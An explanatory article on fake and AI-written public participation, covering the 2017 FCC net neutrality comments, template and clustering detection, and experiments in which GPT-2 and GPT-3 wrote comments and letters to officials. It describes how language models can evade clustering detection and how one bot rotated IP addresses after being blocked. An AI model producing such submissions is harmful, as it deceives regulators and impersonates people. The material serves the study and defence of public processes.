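# Undisclosed AI participants in technical standards and policy deliberation

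## How rulemaking, standards bodies and Wikipedia weigh what participants say

An undisclosed AI participant is an account or submission that appears to come from an ordinary person but whose text or conduct comes mainly from artificial intelligence. Examples include a letter to a regulator that a private citizen seems to have written but a language model composed, and an account that argues in an engineering discussion with no engineer behind it. Such participants matter most in institutions that accept contributions from almost anyone. These include US government agencies, which must invite comments on the rules they propose; the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards; and Wikipedia. All three check little about who is speaking, and a company with money at stake in a rule, a protocol or an encyclopedia article has an obvious reason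 to take advantage of that.

Rulemaking agencies, standards bodies and Wikipedia do not decide by counting how many participants support a position. This is their main protection against large numbers of invented supporters, and how well it works depends on the details of their procedures.

### Notice and comment

Congress writes many statutes in broad terms and leaves agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to fill in the detail by issuing rules. For most rules, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a procedure called notice and comment. The agency first publishes its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with its reasons and its legal authority. It then opens a comment period, during which anyone may write in. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), this period lasts 30 to 60 days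 for most rules and 180 days or more for some complex ones. The comments go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking, which most agencies keep on Regulations.gov.

The Act requires agency staff to consider the comments they receive. It does not explicitly require them to reply, but the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) that agencies must also "respond to significant comments". The administrative lawyer Ronald Levin explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025) that courts had long treated written answers as part of reasoned decision-making before the Supreme Court made them a procedural requirement. Under the usual test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure or purely speculative, or points buried in a long advocacy document.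 It is hard to tell which comments need a full answer, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the Treasury should have responded more fully to the same letter from a land conservancy about tax deductions.

Agencies answer comments in the preamble to the final rule, and a court can block the rule over one missing answer. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal plan against air pollution that drifts across state lines because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to the objection that the plan might no longer be cost-effective if it covered fewer states. The four dissenting justices wrote that only one comment in a very large docket had raised the point, and that it did so ambiguously.

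Agencies do not have to count comments, and the Office of the Federal Register says they may not base a final rule on the number of comments for or against it. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov tells the public that the process "is not a vote". The EPA advises that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters, though it allows that public support or opposition "may help guide important public policies". In a footnote to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, leaves aside what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the numbers. So an agency cannot defend a rule in court by citing a tally, but its leaders can still notice how many comments each side received.

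### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has participants rather than members. They take part as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists, in working groups that each have one or more chairs. Many work for companies with an interest in the outcome. IETF documents usually print the author's employer beside the author's name. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), for example, shows that Pete Resnick worked for the chip maker Qualcomm.

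Resnick's memo, RFC 7282, is the fullest account of how the IETF makes decisions. It is informational, not binding, and Resnick wrote it partly because working groups were sliding into majority voting. The IETF's rule is rough consensus, which does not require unanimity, since that would let one stubborn person block everything, but does require the group to deal with every technical objection. The group can do so by changing the design, or by considering the objection properly and concluding that the fix would be worse than the flaw. It can reach rough consensus over an objection it has weighed and rejected, but not over one it has ignored.

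Resnick argues that even a large majority does not establish consensus if an objection goes unanswered. Suppose five people in a working group of more than a hundred warn that a protocol will congest the network and has no means of backing off when that happens. If nobody answers them, there is still no consensus, even if a hundred people say yes when the chair asks whether the document is ready.

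In Resnick's reverse case, half a dozen experts choose a well-tried algorithm over one member's more elegant alternative, which they have discussed and found riskier. That member then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages supporting the alternative. The chair writes to each of them asking for any new information and gets no reply. Resnick argues that the chair may then declare rough consensus against the hundred, because the group has already answered their objection. Chairs defeat "vote stuffing" by looking for open issues instead of counting supporters.

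### Consensus on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors mostly work under pseudonyms, and newcomers can edit most articles immediately. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit stands until someone disputes or reverts it. The editors involved then discuss it on the talk page attached to the article. If they cannot agree, they can ask for a third opinion or open a request for comment, which formally invites uninvolved editors to join the discussion. Administrators can block people for misconduct, but they do not rule on content. If a discussion about changing an article ends without agreement, the earlier version usually stays.

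Wikipedia's consensus policy puts the quality of an argument, judged by its support in published sources and Wikipedia's own rules, above the number of people making it. "I just like it" counts for almost nothing. The policy also forbids using sockpuppets, several accounts that one person or firm secretly runs, to influence a discussion. *Wisdom of the crowd*, an essay by Wikipedia editors that does not have the force of policy, still gives weight to numbers. It argues that the more people take part, the more safely one can infer that the side with more supporters has the stronger argument. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects that consensus once meant a fair statement of competing positions, whereas now someone has to judge which arguments are better.

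### Three facts that a participant can hide

People who read a comment or message usually assume that its apparent author wrote it, that the person named on it agreed to the use of their name, and that any sponsor is disclosed. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true.

A contribution can mislead readers about who wrote it, whose views it represents or who paid for it, while being accurate about the other two. A retired nurse might ask a chatbot for a comment against a hospital staffing rule and file the result unread, including a harrowing night shift that the software made up. She used her real name and nobody paid her, but the testimony isn't hers. A cycling club might publish a letter about road design that openly names its secretary as the writer, and an overeager member might then file copies in the names of forty neighbours without asking them. The authorship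 is clear and no money changed hands, but forty people appear to have taken a position they never took. Lawyers who study rulemaking call these malattributed comments. An engineer might post to an IETF list in her own words and under her own name, but leave out that a chip maker pays her a monthly fee to promote the design she is praising.

Using AI does not by itself conceal any of this. A fisherman who speaks little English might dictate his objections to a catch limit in Portuguese, have a language model translate them, check the translation with his daughter, and sign the letter with a note about the software. The ideas and the responsibility are his, so his letter is an AI-assisted contribution, unlike the nurse's. If he forgot the note, readers would know less about how the English was produced, but they would still be right about who was speaking and why.

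Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so there is seldom a real name to steal. An account implies only that one separate person is behind it. A firm that runs six accounts gives the false impression that six people are taking part, even though it impersonates no one.

People can also hide these facts without AI. Michael Herz, a law professor, describes a case in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* (2020). In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, proposed a rule on the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said he had been most struck by letters from ordinary investors, including two military veterans, a retired teacher and a single mother. Reporters later found that an industry group, the 60 Plus Association, had organised and written the letters, with money from supporters of the proposal. The veterans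 were the brother and the cousin of the group's chair. Nearly everyone whose name was used had consented, but the letters concealed who had written and paid for them.

### How hidden participation distorts a body that does not vote

Clayton's speech illustrates the most direct route. The staff who draft a rule may ignore a pile of form letters, but Herz concedes that the political appointees above them may look for "confirmation or selling points" and may take heart from apparent support. Elected members of state and local boards have still more reason to care what the public seems to want. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, writing in ProMarket (2021), names two further audiences for comments, Congress, which can overturn a rule, and the press, which reports which side is winning. In Feld's account, broadband companies paid for comments in the 2017 net neutrality dispute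 to give the regulator "cover" for a decision it was already inclined to make, and which Public Knowledge had opposed. Herz doubts that the investors' letters changed the outcome at the Securities and Exchange Commission and thinks they mostly served as something to cite. Citing them still misleads the public about who wanted the rule, but that is a smaller distortion than a changed rule.

Large volumes of text also take up the time of the people who must read them. Herz borrows the term "haystack problem" from other scholars for the risk that valuable comments disappear among worthless ones. Software that groups identical letters can handle a traditional mass comment campaign, in which thousands of people send the same text. It works poorly when every letter is worded differently, and a language model can reword letters at almost no cost. The duty to respond makes this worse, because staff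 cannot discard an unfamiliar letter until they know it raises nothing significant. Levin reports an older complaint that well-funded interest groups bombard agencies with comments for strategic advantage.

IETF volunteers are similarly exposed. According to Resnick, a group must address a substantive issue even if the person who raised it has since disappeared, so someone who can produce plausible objections with little effort can keep a group busy for a long time. Eggert and Lear's *IETF Community Moderation* (2025), a draft moderation policy, would treat unsolicited bulk messages as disruptive. But it also protects respectful discussion within a forum's scope, and a polite program posting one relevant message at a time would appear to be engaging in such discussion.

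A participant who invents expertise can mislead others with a single contribution. A comment may claim that its author has run a dialysis clinic for twenty years and that the proposed record-keeping would take a nurse off the floor every afternoon. An agency has few ways to check this, and the claim is useful as evidence only if such a person exists. ACUS notes that false attribution is most likely to deceive when commenters claim knowledge from their own situation. An IETF participant who reports that a protocol failed on a large network relies on the same kind of trust. Wikipedia is less vulnerable because a claim about an article's content needs a published source, whoever makes it.

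The last route is agreement among participants. Suppose five engineers, apparently from five firms, tell an IETF working group that they have considered an objection and can live with the flaw. The chair may reasonably take this as a sign that the group has weighed the matter, but if one client pays all five, the chair has heard from only one interested party. The Wikipedia essay relies on the gain in accuracy that comes from independent judgments. If eleven editors each judge a dispute correctly 60 percent of the time, and do so independently, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. Eleven accounts under one operator are right no more often than the operator is, and an operator working for a client may not be trying to judge the dispute correctly.

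Resnick's defence against recruits also relies on their having nothing to say when the chair writes to them, which is how the chair identified the hundred colleagues. A language model would have supplied an answer for each of them, and the chair would have had to work out whether a hundred fluent replies contained any new technical information.

### The view that only the argument matters

Herz makes the best case for worrying less, arguing that it is easy to fake a vote but "impossible to fake a useful comment". Stuffing a ballot box produces the wrong result by definition, because the right result of an election is the tally of valid votes. A fake supporter doesn't change the right result of a rulemaking, because that depends on law, facts and reasoning. Herz cites a comment to the Federal Highway Administration about how to measure states' progress on transport. It was submitted under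 the name "Elvis Presley" and was one of 5,858 identical copies of a text that a cyclists' association had evidently drafted. The points were sensible and the agency discussed them in its final rule, as it should have done whoever submitted them.

In *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), Balla, Bull, Dooling, Herz and three colleagues later came to a similar conclusion. They wrote that such comments were not a crisis for the regulatory state and that they knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm. They drew on interviews in 2020 with staff at a handful of agencies, whom they did not choose as a representative sample. Feld had already criticized this sort of evidence, comparing officials who say that mass comments never sway them to doctors who say the same about gifts from drug companies. Neither side had measured the influence of mass comments,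 and Herz wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had done the empirical work.

The argument is right wherever a reader can test a contribution without trusting its author. A lawyer can look up the statute that a comment cites. An engineer can work out whether a protocol lacks a way to back off under congestion, regardless of whether the warning came from a rival firm, a teenager or a program. Discarding such a point because of its source would make the rule or protocol worse, and would punish people like the fisherman, who need help with the wording.

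This argument fails for testimony, where the commenter's experience is the evidence. Herz grants that a commenter's biography can affect the weight of a comment, and that an agency should know if the commenter has a stake. He classes this as a general problem of accuracy, separate from false names, and thinks agencies handle it well because they have experts and hear from other commenters. That is a fair reply when a false claim is one among many and other commenters know better. It is weaker when the invented witnesses corroborate one another, or when the claim concerns something few outsiders can observe. Herz also observed in 2020 that malattributed comments had "so far" contained little false information because they contained little information of any kind. A campaign can now give each borrowed name its own clinic, staffing figures and reason for opposing the rule.

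## The net neutrality comments of 2017

Herz was responding to the uproar over a 2017 proposal by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, telephone and internet companies. The FCC proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking, slowing or charging extra for any of it. It had adopted the rules in 2015 under Tom Wheeler, President Obama's appointee. Ajit Pai, who became chair under President Trump, sought to repeal them, as the large broadband companies wanted.

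The public could comment from 27 April to 30 August 2017. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* reports 21.7 million electronic comments, more than five times the total in 2014, when the FCC was considering the rules. About three million more arrived after the official close, according to Balla and colleagues' *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, so some accounts give a total of 25 million.

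New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman began investigating the comments in May 2017. Letitia James, who later held the office, published the findings in May 2021 as *How U.S. Companies & Partisans Hack Democracy to Undermine Your Voice*. Her investigators concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. More than 8.5 million of the fake comments impersonated real people and came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, according to her press release, reprinted as 100 Percent Bronx's *Attorney General James Issues Report* (2021). Another 9.3 million supported net neutrality under invented identities. Investigators traced 7.7 million of those to one college student and could not find the source of the other 1.6 million, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

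| Origin | Comments | Names used | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded campaign | over 8.5 million | real people, without consent | repeal the rules |
| One student | 7.7 million | invented | keep the rules |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | invented | keep the rules |
| Not identified as fake | roughly 4 million | mixed | mixed |

The programs used in 2017 copied names from lists, combined names and streets at random, and filled in the blanks in prewritten sentences. Neither side used a large language model.

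### From the broadband companies to "Sarah Reeves"

The industry acted through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox and several trade associations. It spent about $8.2 million on its repeal campaign, and three large companies, which the Attorney General did not name, supplied 47, 16 and 16 percent of the budget, according to Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments*. Of the total, $4.2 million went to gathering comments, slightly less than 50 cents for each fake one.

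The organisers also used Feld's word, "cover". The investigators' account, quoted by Law & Crime, describes a plan to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that he wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

The campaign relied on lead generators to find supporters. These firms collect people's names and contact details and sell them to marketers. Most of the comments were to come through co-registration. A person signing up online for a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product, for example, would also see a request to join the campaign against net neutrality. Anyone who agreed would have a comment filed in their name. Even if the firms had done this honestly, they would have recruited people who had come for something else.

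Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021) quotes the investigators as writing that six lead generators committed fraud and that most of them never showed consumers the request to comment. The firms took names they had bought or collected months or years earlier for other purposes and passed them off as new recruits. Fluent, a New York firm, accounted for about 4.8 million of the resulting comments. ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* says that when consumers complained, Fluent invented web pages that appeared to show the request.

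BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* had already traced one branch of the campaign in 2019, from the client to the submitted comments. Broadband for America worked with Ralph Reed, a prominent strategist of the Christian right, and his firm Century Strategies. Reed used Media Bridge, a Virginia consultancy whose founder, Shane Cory, advertised its skill at "overwhelming government agencies" with public submissions. Cory hired LCX Digital, a small advertising agency in Southern California, to find the commenters.

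LCX claimed that its online advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people, but the Attorney General's investigators found that none of them had agreed to anything. LCX had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from records that a hacker stole and that had been available to download since 2016. It took most of the remaining 100,000 or so from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. The investigators did not name the agency, but BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* identified it as LCX.

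Cory then uploaded the comments to the FCC in bulk. One, in the name of Sarah Reeves of Eugene, Oregon, argued for repeal, although Reeves strongly supported net neutrality. She also found a comment in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it was dated. The FCC gave her no way to remove either comment.

This chain could be traced because the upload records showed which account had sent each batch. The reporters checked the email addresses in Cory's 1.9 million comments against known data breaches and found that 94 percent appeared in a single one, from a company called Modern Business Solutions. No other large uploader's addresses overlapped with that breach by more than half. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. That could explain matching email addresses, but other details matched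 too. The breached file contained a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, and a comment to the FCC had apparently been submitted under that name with the same details. In a random check of 100 comments, the names and street addresses followed the file's pattern, including an address with underscores instead of spaces.

Almost all of the other 6 percent matched names from a 2016 docket on cable set-top boxes. Supposedly, about 100,000 people had commented on set-top boxes, and some 99.9 percent of them commented again a year later on net neutrality. No recruiter could reach nearly everyone on such a list again, let alone persuade them to comment.

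The intermediaries denied knowing of any fraud. Reed's lawyer said Century Strategies had told its vendors to verify identities and had received assurances that they did. Media Bridge correctly pointed out that it had filed under its own name and given the FCC contact details, but it had not established whether the people named in the comments had agreed to them. Each firm in the chain had a promise from the firm below it.

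The same firms did similar work elsewhere. In early 2017, Texas legislators received more than 17,000 letters in favour of subsidies for private schooling and homeschooling. The nonprofit behind the campaign had hired the consulting firm of Mary Cheney, a daughter of the former vice president, and that firm had hired LCX. The nonprofit's chair told BuzzFeed News that her group had never heard of LCX until the allegations surfaced. According to LCX's records, Texans were as likely to sign at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., and all eleven signers from the small town of Keene had used IP addresses belonging to Major League Baseball's media company in New York. James's office counted more than 100 other campaigns by three of the lead generators and found fraud in nearly all of them.

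### The student's 7.7 million comments

The student on the other side, a 19-year-old studying computer science in California, single-handedly filed almost as many comments as the whole industry campaign. A program generated each commenter by randomly combining first names, surnames, street numbers, streets and cities, probably using the website Fake Name Generator. Some of the pro-neutrality comments gave addresses on streets that did not exist in the named city. Fierce Network and ITPro attribute all 9.3 million invented identities to the student, but the Attorney General's office attributed only "most" of them to the student.

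Both sets of comments deceived the FCC about how many people had commented. The student used made-up names, so no one found a stranger's opinion published under their own name. The industry's contractors, however, attributed comments to millions of real people who had not written them, including some who believed the opposite and some who were dead. One person told James's office that using a dead father's name in this way was "extremely sick and disrespectful".

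Real names also helped the campaign because an official who looked up a commenter would find someone living at the address. But a reporter could write to the people named and ask whether they had submitted the comments.

### How a template makes a million different letters

Some of the industry's comments were identical copies of a letter, which are easy to spot. More than a million others varied in wording because a program had split a fixed comment into short segments and stored several interchangeable phrases for each.

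A simplified template with four options for each numbered slot shows how quickly the variety grows: "I (1) the FCC to (2) the (3) (4) on (5), which (6) ordinary users."

| Slot | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | ask, urge, advise, beg |
| 2 | undo, rescind, overturn, repeal |
| 3 | 2015, existing, Obama-era, current |
| 4 | rules, regulations, restrictions, controls |
| 5 | broadband, the internet, the web, online services |
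| 6 | harm, burden, frustrate, penalise |

One letter reads "I urge the FCC to repeal the existing controls on broadband, which frustrate ordinary users". Another reads "I ask the FCC to undo the 2015 rules on the web, which harm ordinary users". The sentence has six slots with four choices each, and the choices combine freely, so there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sentences. Two picked at random will match in only one and a half slots on average. Each further slot multiplies the total by four, so eleven slots give more than four million sentences.

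The template had about 20 segments. Quartz's *A spambot made over a million anti-net neutrality comments to the FCC* (2017) calculates that only three options for each would allow 3 to the 20th power, or about 3.5 billion, versions. A typical comment praised "a light-touch approach" to regulation, which other comments replaced with "a hands-off framework" or "a free-market system". Jeff Kao, the data scientist who uncovered the template, told Quartz that he could probably write such a program in about an hour.

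The words were therefore nearly free. The campaign had to pay for names, and its contractors economised by stealing them.

### Kao's clustering analysis

Kao published *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* on HackerNoon in November 2017, three weeks before the FCC voted. He had downloaded more than 22 million comments. He removed exact copies by computing a short digital fingerprint for each text and keeping one text per fingerprint, which left 2,955,182 distinct texts. Removing exact copies alone would have treated every filled-in template as a separate person's writing.

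Kao then compared the comments by meaning. He used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words by analysing large amounts of text. Words used in similar ways, such as "rescind" and "overturn", get similar numbers. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a comment gives one point that roughly represents what the comment is about. Replacing a word with a synonym barely moves that point, so letters from one template lie close together even when they share few exact phrases. Kao found these letters with a clustering algorithm, which groups nearby points.

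Kao's analysis produced nearly 150 clusters of comments. The largest on the repeal side held 1.3 million comments, and almost every text in it was different, though the tone and the sequence of ideas were the same. Kao lined up the sentences with a pattern-matching tool and found the slots where the wording varied. He noted that a few comments occurred twice and none more often, which is about what chance would produce. A program making 1.3 million random picks from 3.5 billion possible versions would repeat itself roughly 240 times and would almost certainly never use the same version three times.

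Pew's researchers also found a sign of automation in the timestamps. On 24 May, the FCC received 86,237 comments with this structure in the same second, no two of them identical. But bulk filing was common on both sides. The largest burst, 475,482 comments in one second on 19 July, was almost entirely pro-neutrality messages based on a text from the campaign website battleforthenet.com. Pew cautioned that simultaneous filing is not improper in itself, and that a third party may have taken an organisation's text and submitted it.

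Similarly, Kao's clustering shows that many comments share an origin but not whether the people named agreed to them, since an honest campaign could also offer its supporters computer-varied wording. BuzzFeed News settled that question for the 1.3 million comments when it found Kao's template comments in Cory's uploads, beside the breached addresses. Clustering also depends on the comments making the same points in the same order, which a language model can easily avoid.

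Fewer than 800,000 comments, 3 to 4 percent of the total, were neither copies nor members of a cluster. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found three that clearly favoured repeal. That implies that 99.7 percent of the comments in this group favoured keeping the rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 99.12 to 99.90 percent. Kao disclosed that he had once been a summer clerk for Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner who championed net neutrality. He published his data and code so that others could check the result.

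Others reached similar conclusions. In May 2017, early in the comment period, the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett set aside one anti-neutrality comment that had been filed 440,000 times and found that about 97 percent of the nearly 700,000 others supported the rules (Pressman, 2017, *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*). A Stanford report gives the same figure as Kao, three in 1,000, but it builds on Kao's data and so is not an independent measurement (introduced in Singel, 2018, *Filtering Out the Bots*).

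These figures describe people who cared enough to write their own comment, at a time when the comedian John Oliver was urging his television audience to do so, not the public as a whole. Kao's filter also removed form letters that people had signed sincerely. Still, he counted about 8.6 million pro-repeal comments among the 300 largest groups of similar comments, and the Attorney General later found over 8.5 million fake comments from the industry's campaign. The two counts used different methods, so the difference between them means little, but very few of the pro-repeal form letters can have been genuine.

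### Asking the people named

While Kao analysed the texts, *Wall Street Journal* reporters James Grimaldi and Paul Overberg worked with a research firm to survey people whose email addresses appeared on 818,000 identical comments supporting repeal. Of a random sample of 2,757, 72 percent said they had nothing to do with the comment, according to the extract in MacDailyNews' *Millions of people post 'net neutrality' comments on FCC docket* (2017). The Journal also found people who had unwittingly given permission.

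Startup Policy Lab, a research group, asked a random sample of 450,000 commenters whether they had submitted the text quoted to them. Among those who replied about a pro-repeal comment, 88 percent said they had not, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017).

Low response rates limit what such surveys can establish. The Journal sent nearly a million questionnaires across several agencies' dockets, according to the Benton Institute's *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake*, and Brookings puts the replies at 19,000, or about 2 percent. Of the respondents, 41 percent denied having commented. People angry at finding their names misused were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for the docket as a whole. But nearly 7,800 people told the Journal that comments in their names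 were false, and some of those comments favoured regulation. The survey identified specific entries that the FCC could have investigated before it voted.

### What the FCC did with the comments

The FCC had made little attempt to establish who was commenting. Its form was supposed to confirm each email address, but Pew could verify that this had happened for only 3 percent of comments. The address example@example.com appeared on 7,513 comments. When Schneiderman disclosed his investigation in November 2017, he said that the FCC had given his office "no substantive response" in six months. He and several members of Congress asked the FCC to delay its vote, but it refused and repealed the rules on 14 December, voting 3–2 along party lines.

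The FCC's legal defence was that the false names did not matter because it had considered the content of submissions and not their signatures. Herz recounts in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* that the agency made this argument in the order itself and then in letters from Pai to members of Congress. Jessica Rosenworcel, one of the dissenting commissioners, replied that the agency had decided "based on a public record littered with problems".

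The comments probably did not change the outcome. The FCC adopted the rules in 2015 by the same margin as the 2017 repeal, also along party lines. Before the 2015 vote, the conservative group American Commitment had gathered nearly 800,000 opposing submissions with Cory's help and claimed a "landslide". Party control, rather than public sentiment, explains both votes. Feld, too, thought the FCC was already inclined to repeal, and no published evidence shows that a commissioner changed position because of the comment totals.

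The fake comments still did harm, because once nearly everyone knew that the docket was full of them, it became easier to disregard all of it, including the several hundred thousand people who had written for themselves. Singel complained that even after the vote the FCC made no effort to help anyone understand what Americans had actually told it. If the fake comments affected the politics of repeal, they probably did so by making a very one-sided response look muddled.

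In 2019 the FCC acknowledged, in response to a request from the *New York Times*, that it could not track where comments in its system came from. The same year, staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Abuses of the Federal Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Process*. They found that agencies lacked procedures for identifying and dealing with mass, falsely attributed and computer-generated comments, and urged agencies to do much more to ensure that dockets held real comments from real people. The FCC, by contrast, had just argued that commenters' identities were irrelevant to its decision. Herz thought the subcommittee staff's concern was overdone.

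### Who paid

Only lead generators paid penalties. In May 2021 Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000. The three had supplied about 5.4 million of the comments, and the settlements also required them to reform how they ran future campaigns. Fluent called its conduct "legacy practices" and said the agreement would have little effect on how it served clients, according to the Reuters story *US broadband industry funded fake net neutrality comments*. In May 2023 LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay a total of $615,000, according to Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023). The six firms' payments came to about $5 million, somewhat more than Broadband for America had spent on comments, though several of the firms had also earned money from many other campaigns.

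The broadband companies, Broadband for America and its lobbying firm paid no penalties. James's office had not found evidence that they had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC* quotes the investigators as lacking evidence of such knowledge "at the inception of the campaign", but they added that the organisers had later ignored significant red flags. Media Bridge was not among the six firms that settled. There was also no sign in 2021 that the student, whom the investigators did not name, had faced a penalty.

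Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies That Helped Telecom* (2023) objected that the companies that financed the scheme had escaped both fines and public identification. The objection has force, because liability depended on what a client knew, and clients knew less with each layer of subcontractors. Federal prosecution was not an obvious alternative. The Journal noted that knowingly making a false statement to a US agency is a felony, but Herz doubted that malattributed comments clearly broke any law, and Balla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had found them to violate federal law. James asked legislators to strengthen the law against deceptive and unauthorised comments, and asked agencies to hold advocacy groups and their vendors responsible for what they file in other people's names.

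## Experiments with AI-written comments, letters and forum posts

Kao detected the net neutrality letters because they came from templates. A language model, a program that composes text by repeatedly predicting the next words, can write letters without templates. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that anyone could download and train further. That October a Harvard undergraduate used it to write more than half of the comments in a federal consultation.

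### A thousand invented comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which states and the federal government fund jointly. In 2019 Idaho asked the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) for permission to make some recipients report that they were working, and CMS invited public comments. The comments could matter in court even though this was not a rulemaking. Judges had already blocked similar plans in three states because, according to Max Weiss, officials had not properly considered comments showing that the plans worked against Medicaid's purpose.

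Weiss had spent the summer working for groups that defend Medicaid and had seen how much effort they put into collecting good comments, according to Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020). He wondered how hard it would be to invent them. As Weiss reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* (2019), he downloaded 18,896 comments that people had sent CMS about similar plans in 17 states. He replaced the names of the states, cities and governors with Idaho's and trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on the edited comments. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss looked through 2,082 of them and kept 1,001, discarding the rest as incoherent or off topic.

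A short program ran on an old laptop for a little over four days, pasting comments into the comment form one at a time and submitting them at random intervals. After 897 comments the site stopped loading, apparently because someone had blocked the laptop's IP address, so the program sent the other 104 through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The site accepted all 1,001, which made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments on the plan. Weiss put the cost at less than $100.

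Many of the comments argued that the plan would take coverage away from eligible people, the kind of point that had decided the earlier court cases. Others offered testimony from supposed commenters, including someone who had been a social worker for over 35 years and a diabetic whose daughter had high blood pressure. These comments contained made-up evidence, whereas the fake comments in 2017 had contained little but opinion.

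To find out whether people could tell the difference, Weiss recruited 198 paid readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and screened them with six easy examples. The 108 who got at least five right each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 that GPT-2 had written and 50 that people had sent to the same consultation. On average they were right 49.63 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, and nobody got more than 15 out of 20. They judged 69 percent of the GPT-2 comments and 67 percent of the human ones to be human.

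None of the readers who saw a comment beginning "As a physician and health educator" recognized that the program had written it. But they often suspected real commenters who used stray brackets, wrote "Medicare" for Medicaid, or left in the words "Insert Comment Here", probably from a campaign's form.

The experiment proves less than the title of Weiss's paper suggests. The readers were paid strangers, not officials with years of experience handling Medicaid applications. They spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment and saw only short comments that had passed Weiss's own screening. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told CMS what he had done, so its staff had hardly any time to weigh the docket with the false comments in it. He showed that the website would accept the comments and that lay readers could not identify them. It is unknown how officials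 would have judged them, and they could not have influenced the decision on Idaho.

Withdrawing the comments early was also his main ethical safeguard. Weiss had ended every comment with one of ten short tags, and he gave CMS a list of his submissions so that staff could remove them. He wrote that the agency was understanding. He refused to publish his submission program, but he opposed criminal penalties for automated comments, arguing that they would deter researchers and have little effect on people who were unlikely to be caught.

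Latanya Sweeney, who edited the journal that published the paper, told the Harvard Gazette that several federal groups were making changes because of it. In 2021 the General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, added Google's reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy*. Weiss had urged agencies to adopt such a test, though the site he had used was Medicaid.gov. The White House's *Modernizing the regulatory comment process* (2024) confirmed that Regulations.gov still used the tool and promised further checks. Such a test makes it harder for a program to file a thousand comments, but it doesn't stop a person from pasting in a chatbot's comment.

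### Letters to 7,000 state legislators

Weiss had tested strangers in place of officials, but the Cornell University political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner wrote to officials directly. They explained the design of their experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings.

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner had students write letters to state legislators on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education, one from the left and one from the right on each issue. They gave the 12 letters to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as examples and had it write 100 new ones for each position. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 legislators, about five each. Kreps and Kriner counted the replies. They reasoned that a busy office would not answer a plainly robotic message, so a lower reply rate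 for GPT-3's letters would show that staff found them less credible. Earlier researchers had used the same method to look for racial discrimination, by sending legislators similar letters under different names.

Legislators answered 15.4 percent of the AI-written emails and 17.3 percent of the human-written ones, according to Cornell's own account, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The gap is small, but with so many emails it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two rates were almost the same on gun control and health. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did worse on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, by about four percentage points at most. The results for single issues are rough. If the emails were spread evenly, each issue had about 5,400, and chance alone could shift the gap on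 any one issue by about two points in either direction.
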